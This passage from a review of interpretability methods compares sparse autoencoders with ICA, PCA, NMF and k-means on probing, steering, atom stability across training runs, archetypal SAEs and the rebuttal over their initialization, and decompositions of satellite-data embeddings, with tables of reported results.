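Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, checks whether a few atoms hold the information about a known topic, without changing the model. For news articles, for example, it picks the atoms that best separate world news from other news, trains a simple classifier on those atoms alone, and measures its accuracy on unseen articles. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on all three models. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a sparse coding method that needs little training. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested design let the researchers test smaller dictionaries.

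The second test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the atoms most associated with a topic and checks whether classifiers for that topic get worse while classifiers for other topics stay the same. Liu and Han compared only ICA and public SAEs on this test. ICA did better when they removed a small or moderate number of atoms, but with more atoms removed, SAEs did as well and sometimes better.

In both tests, the methods could use the same number of atoms but had very different numbers to choose from. ICA finds at most one component per dimension of the activation, and the test splits each component into a positive and a negative side. The SAE for Gemma has about 16,000 atoms. A single ICA component is likely to carry more of the activation than a single SAE atom, so removing it changes the activation more, which gives ICA an advantage when the methods can use only a few atoms. Liu and Han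 also caution that the perturbation score is sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

Shafran and colleagues tried to steer a model's writing by amplifying one concept while it continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, and on the same scale for fluency. Semi-NMF beat both the public SAEs and the SAEs of equal size in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

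Steering was still weak in absolute terms. Semi-NMF's combined score on Llama was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 out of a possible 2, even though the researchers counted only the best result for each concept across seven steering strengths and both directions. The ratings look reasonable, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

One experiment shows more directly that a model uses the groups of neurons that Semi-NMF finds. In GPT-2 Large, the atoms for the seven days of the week shared a set of neurons. Amplifying that set raised the model's score for each day as the next word by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Sunday raised the score for Sunday by 2.6 and lowered the scores for the other six days.

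Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA because two earlier studies had found them weaker than SAEs in causal tests. The case for leaving out PCA is fairly good. Barez and colleagues report that it did worse than most baselines at steering and detection in a 2025 benchmark, although it beats SAEs at some tests of where a model stores information. The case is weaker for ICA because one of the two studies is the source of the scikit-learn baseline that Liu and Han criticise, so it is still unclear how ICA and Semi-NMF compare at steering.

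The concepts that most affect a model's predictions may also differ from those that are easiest to understand. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compared ICA, a standard SAE and three other methods on seven language models. They measured a concept's influence by removing it, and its coherence by the similarity in meaning between the sentences that activate it. HI-Concept, a method trained to find influential concepts, had the most effect on predictions. Their own method, an SAE trained together with a classifier, came second on influence but found more coherent concepts, which they describe as a trade-off.

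The size of that trade-off depends on which sentences the average includes. A concept active in 1% of sentences can decide the prediction in each of those sentences and still look unimportant when its influence is averaged over the whole dataset. Le Bail and colleagues therefore also report influence over only the sentences in which a concept is active, which is fairer to methods with sparse codes.

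## Does sparse coding reconstruct better at the cost of stability?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually reconstruct activations more accurately than the older methods at the same sparsity, but training the same SAE twice can produce quite different atoms. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat an atom as a discovery about the network. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights between runs. In one case, with 131,000 atoms, only 30% reappeared across runs.

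In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues give the fullest comparison with older methods and propose a fix for the instability. Critics have since argued that the fix only looked successful because of how the experiment started, and some of their objections may also apply to the stability scores of NMF, k-means and PCA.

### The 2025 comparison

Fel and colleagues ran their most detailed comparison on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. It divides each image into patches and produces 768 numbers per patch. Plain NMF can't handle these numbers because some are negative. The researchers also left out PCA, because its codes are not sparse, and k-means, because it always uses exactly one atom and so can't match an SAE's sparsity. Instead, they used Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, a variant in which each atom is a weighted average of real activations.

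Each dictionary had 2,000 atoms, and 90% of the codes were zero, so each patch still used about 200 atoms, many more than a handful of concepts. Of the three ordinary SAEs, the standard version produces zeros by penalising the sum of the codes, TopK by keeping a fixed number of the largest codes, and JumpReLU by learning a cut-off for each atom. As in 2023, stability is based on the cosine between matched atoms, but these atoms come from four runs with different random seeds. Here higher is better, and 1 means identical dictionaries.

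| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

(Coherence and stable rank describe how alike the atoms within one dictionary are. They become important below.)

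Except for the archetypal SAE, the more accurate methods were much less stable. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new, but it could also mean that every atom shifts somewhat. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a split between recurring and non-recurring atoms in a language model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each atom had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in the other runs. Many atoms recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

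Semi-NMF's low accuracy is odd because a TopK SAE's solution also satisfies Semi-NMF's constraints: its codes are never negative, and its atoms can contain any numbers. A perfect Semi-NMF algorithm with the same sparsity would therefore fit the training data at least as well as the SAE. Semi-NMF did much worse here, presumably because it was trained by gradient descent with a penalty on the codes. The differences in the table may thus reflect the particular algorithms as much as their constraints.

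### Building atoms from real activations

Fel and colleagues suspected that SAE atoms vary because nothing ties them to the data. In an archetypal SAE, each atom must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the toy world, (1, 1, 1) would qualify because it is the average of the ear and grass images. PCA's other atom, (1, 0, −1), would be excluded because the toy activations contain no negative numbers, so their average can't either.

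Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the researchers first used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 centres and built the atoms from those. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short, capped distance from its average. On DINOv2, this version almost matched the TopK SAE's accuracy and was about as stable as the two NMF variants. Its atoms also stayed close to the data, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the nearest real activation, compared with 0.45 for TopK.

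The theoretical argument that archetypal dictionaries are stable is weak, so the case for the method has to depend on experiments. Fel and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far apart two such dictionaries can be, but the limit includes a term proportional to the size of the whole data matrix. This term remains even if both runs use identical data, so the proof doesn't rule out two very different dictionaries.

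One experiment tested whether the atoms line up with directions that a classifier uses. For each class, the researchers found the atom most similar to the classifier's weights for that class, then averaged these similarities over classes. With 32,000 atoms on the image network ConvNeXt, the best archetypal version scored 0.56 and the TopK SAE scored 0.17. They didn't report this score for the older methods.

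### The collage test

The older methods do appear in a test on artificial images with known contents. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages. Each collage combined four objects, such as different gems, from a pool of 9 to 20. They gave each method as many atoms as there were objects in the pool, so that ideally each object would get its own atom. For each object, they picked the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present, and recorded the accuracy.

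On DINOv2, Semi-NMF scored 0.830, the TopK SAE 0.814, ICA 0.809, PCA 0.798 and k-means 0.768. The archetypal SAE scored 0.948. It was also far ahead on three other networks, where the older methods and ordinary SAEs again had similar scores.

Scores around 0.8 are less impressive than they look, because a detector that never responds would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the object pool. Each object appears in about 44% of the collages if the pool has nine objects, and in 20% if it has twenty. K-means probably did not do much better than such a detector.

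The test may also underrate ICA and PCA. It counts an object as present only when a code is above the threshold, but the sign of an ICA or PCA component is arbitrary. A component that turned strongly negative whenever a ruby appeared would score poorly unless someone reversed its sign first, which the paper doesn't mention. The collages otherwise suit ICA well. If the four objects in each are drawn at random, the presence of one object is almost independent of the presence of another, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.05.

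It is also unclear why the archetypal SAE did so well. Convex-NMF builds its atoms from weighted averages too, yet it had the lowest score on all four networks, so the constraint on the atoms can't be the whole explanation.

### The dispute over starting points

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the reported stability comes from initialization. Every archetypal run used the same k-means centres as its initial atoms, which matches the pseudocode in *Archetypal SAE*. The archetypal dictionaries were therefore identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random atoms.

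Brzozowski and Chung distinguish runs that merely agree at the end from runs that start apart and come together. Only the second kind of agreement is evidence that the data determine the atoms. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same k-means centres. They tested it on DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits and on one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured distance as one minus the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, so a lower distance means greater stability.

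| SAE | Starting atoms | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | shared centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK | shared centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE was more stable and more accurate than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung got the same numbers as the ordinary SAE when they removed the archetypal constraint and kept the start, but this isn't separate evidence, because the two models are then the same.

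They also ran archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts and measured the average distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other run. This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. The runs became more similar, but more slowly than ordinary SAEs with random starts, for which the distance fell to 0.17.

These experiments are small. Brzozowski and Chung used one set of hyperparameters, one class of images and one layer of one language model, and they acknowledge that other settings or longer training might change the ranking. The random-start test also used only the language model, although Fel and colleagues designed their method for vision. It seems clear that the published stability score doesn't show that independent archetypal runs converge. We still don't know whether the constraint could help them converge in a large vision model.

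Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about other benefits of archetypal SAEs, and they didn't rerun the collage test. Fel's group does not appear to have replied. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a later study of DINOv2 in the same line of work, came out eight months before the rebuttal. It offers a different reason to build atoms from real activations, namely that the network may represent a concept by closeness to certain landmark points rather than by a single direction.

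### What cosine similarity can hide

Brzozowski and Chung also object to the stability score itself. Cosine compares the directions of atoms from the origin, so two atoms that share a large component get a high score even if the rest of their contents differ. If a constant background adds 5 to every number in the toy world, the ear becomes (7, 6, 5), the grass becomes (5, 6, 7), and their cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.96.

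In DINOv2, the k-means centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with each other, which dropped to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. *Archetypal SAE* reports standardising the activations, which would have removed this similarity, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. They subtract the mean in their own ablations, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on whether *Archetypal SAE* did.

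They didn't examine the NMF variants, but the 2025 table suggests that a similar problem may have raised those scores too, though probably only to a limited extent. Coherence is the largest cosine between any two atoms in a dictionary, so 0.999 shows only that at least one pair is nearly identical. Stable rank better reflects the dictionary as a whole. Semi-NMF's value of 5.4 means that a single direction accounts for about 19% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. With that much overlap, the average cosine between atoms in the same dictionary can be at most 0.19, far below the 0.925 that Semi-NMF scored. Clusters of near-duplicates could add to the effect, because an atom would match well with any member of the right cluster.

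The 2023 stability scores, on which k-means and NMF did much better than PCA, should be read with similar caution, because even unrelated atoms tend to score well if they contain no negative numbers. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Zeros in the atoms would lower this baseline, so it is hard to say how much having no negative numbers raised NMF's score.

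PCA may have had the opposite problem. Reversing the sign of a PCA atom changes nothing if its codes are reversed too, so two runs can find the same axis pointing in opposite directions. Suppose two runs find the same 20 axes, but half are reversed. The ten unreversed axes match perfectly, while the best match for each reversed axis is a different axis at right angles to it, with a cosine of zero. The average cosine is then 0.5, so the score, which is one minus that average, is also 0.5. PCA's published scores were 0.38 to 0.43, so sign flips alone could account for them.

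This is also an inference. Fel and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions correcting for the order of the atoms but not for their signs. Software often sets the signs by a fixed rule, which would make flips rarer. The formula in the 2025 paper allows for reversed signs. In *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026) matched PCA, ICA and NMF components by absolute correlation, then flipped those with negative correlations.

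A low stability score can also exaggerate how much two runs disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the atoms in GPT-2 that rarely reappeared across runs still spanned much the same subspace each time. All matrix factorisation has a similar ambiguity, because many sets of atoms can describe the same space. Removing the unstable atoms also harmed the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

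Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled atoms from several runs, started new SAEs from the most reproducible ones and trained them briefly. These SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, so SAEs can be stable without losing much accuracy. Much of their stability comes from their starting atoms, but those atoms had already reappeared in runs that started independently.

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still explain the same image differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms. In the toy world, if the dictionary has an ear atom, a grass atom and a combined atom for both, and up to two atoms can be active at once, an image with both parts can be coded exactly with either the ear and grass atoms or the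 combined atom alone. Two SAEs could therefore have a perfect stability score even though only one of them activates the ear atom for that image.

### SAEs, PCA, ICA and NMF on satellite data

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with PCA, ICA and NMF on the outputs of AlphaEarth and Tessera, two neural networks that summarise a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as 64 and 128 numbers respectively. The SAEs had 1,024 atoms, of which about 16 were active per square, and the older methods used 16 components. For NMF, they shifted the data to remove negative numbers. They also tested an SAE with fixed random atoms, so training changed only its encoder.

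| Method | Variance explained, AlphaEarth | Variance explained, Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Standard SAE | 93.4% | 82.8% |
| SAE with random atoms | 77.5% | 53.4% |
| PCA | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| ICA | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| NMF | 68.4% | 50.3% |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms per input across a batch, so individual inputs can use more or fewer. PCA and ICA reconstruct equally well because ICA only rescales and rotates PCA's components, so 16 components from either method span the same subspace.

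Much of the SAEs' lead comes from using different atoms for each square, whereas PCA used the same 16 components everywhere. When Benson and colleagues instead kept the 16 largest of all PCA's codes for each square, PCA explained 88% of the variance on AlphaEarth and 72% on Tessera, closing 67% and 50% of the gap to the BatchTopK SAE. The lead can also shrink when more atoms are active. On Copernicus-FM, a third set of satellite data with 768 numbers per location, an SAE with 185 active atoms explained 95.2% of the variance and PCA explained 93.1%.

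Changing the random seed altered the variance explained by less than one percentage point, but Benson and colleagues didn't check whether the atoms stayed the same. They compared the atoms with published maps of land cover, soil and other features. On AlphaEarth, a typical PCA component could help identify 9 of 20 broad concepts, such as water or cropland, while 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's atoms matched at most one. But 89% of the random atoms also matched at most one, which suggests that this specificity came from the sparse codes rather than from what the dictionary had learned.

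The SAEs reconstructed better but also covered fewer concepts than PCA and ICA. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 159 map classes at least one atom could detect better than a set threshold, this time using all 64 components for the older methods. PCA covered 153 classes, ICA 149 and NMF 139, while the three SAEs covered between 111 and 146.
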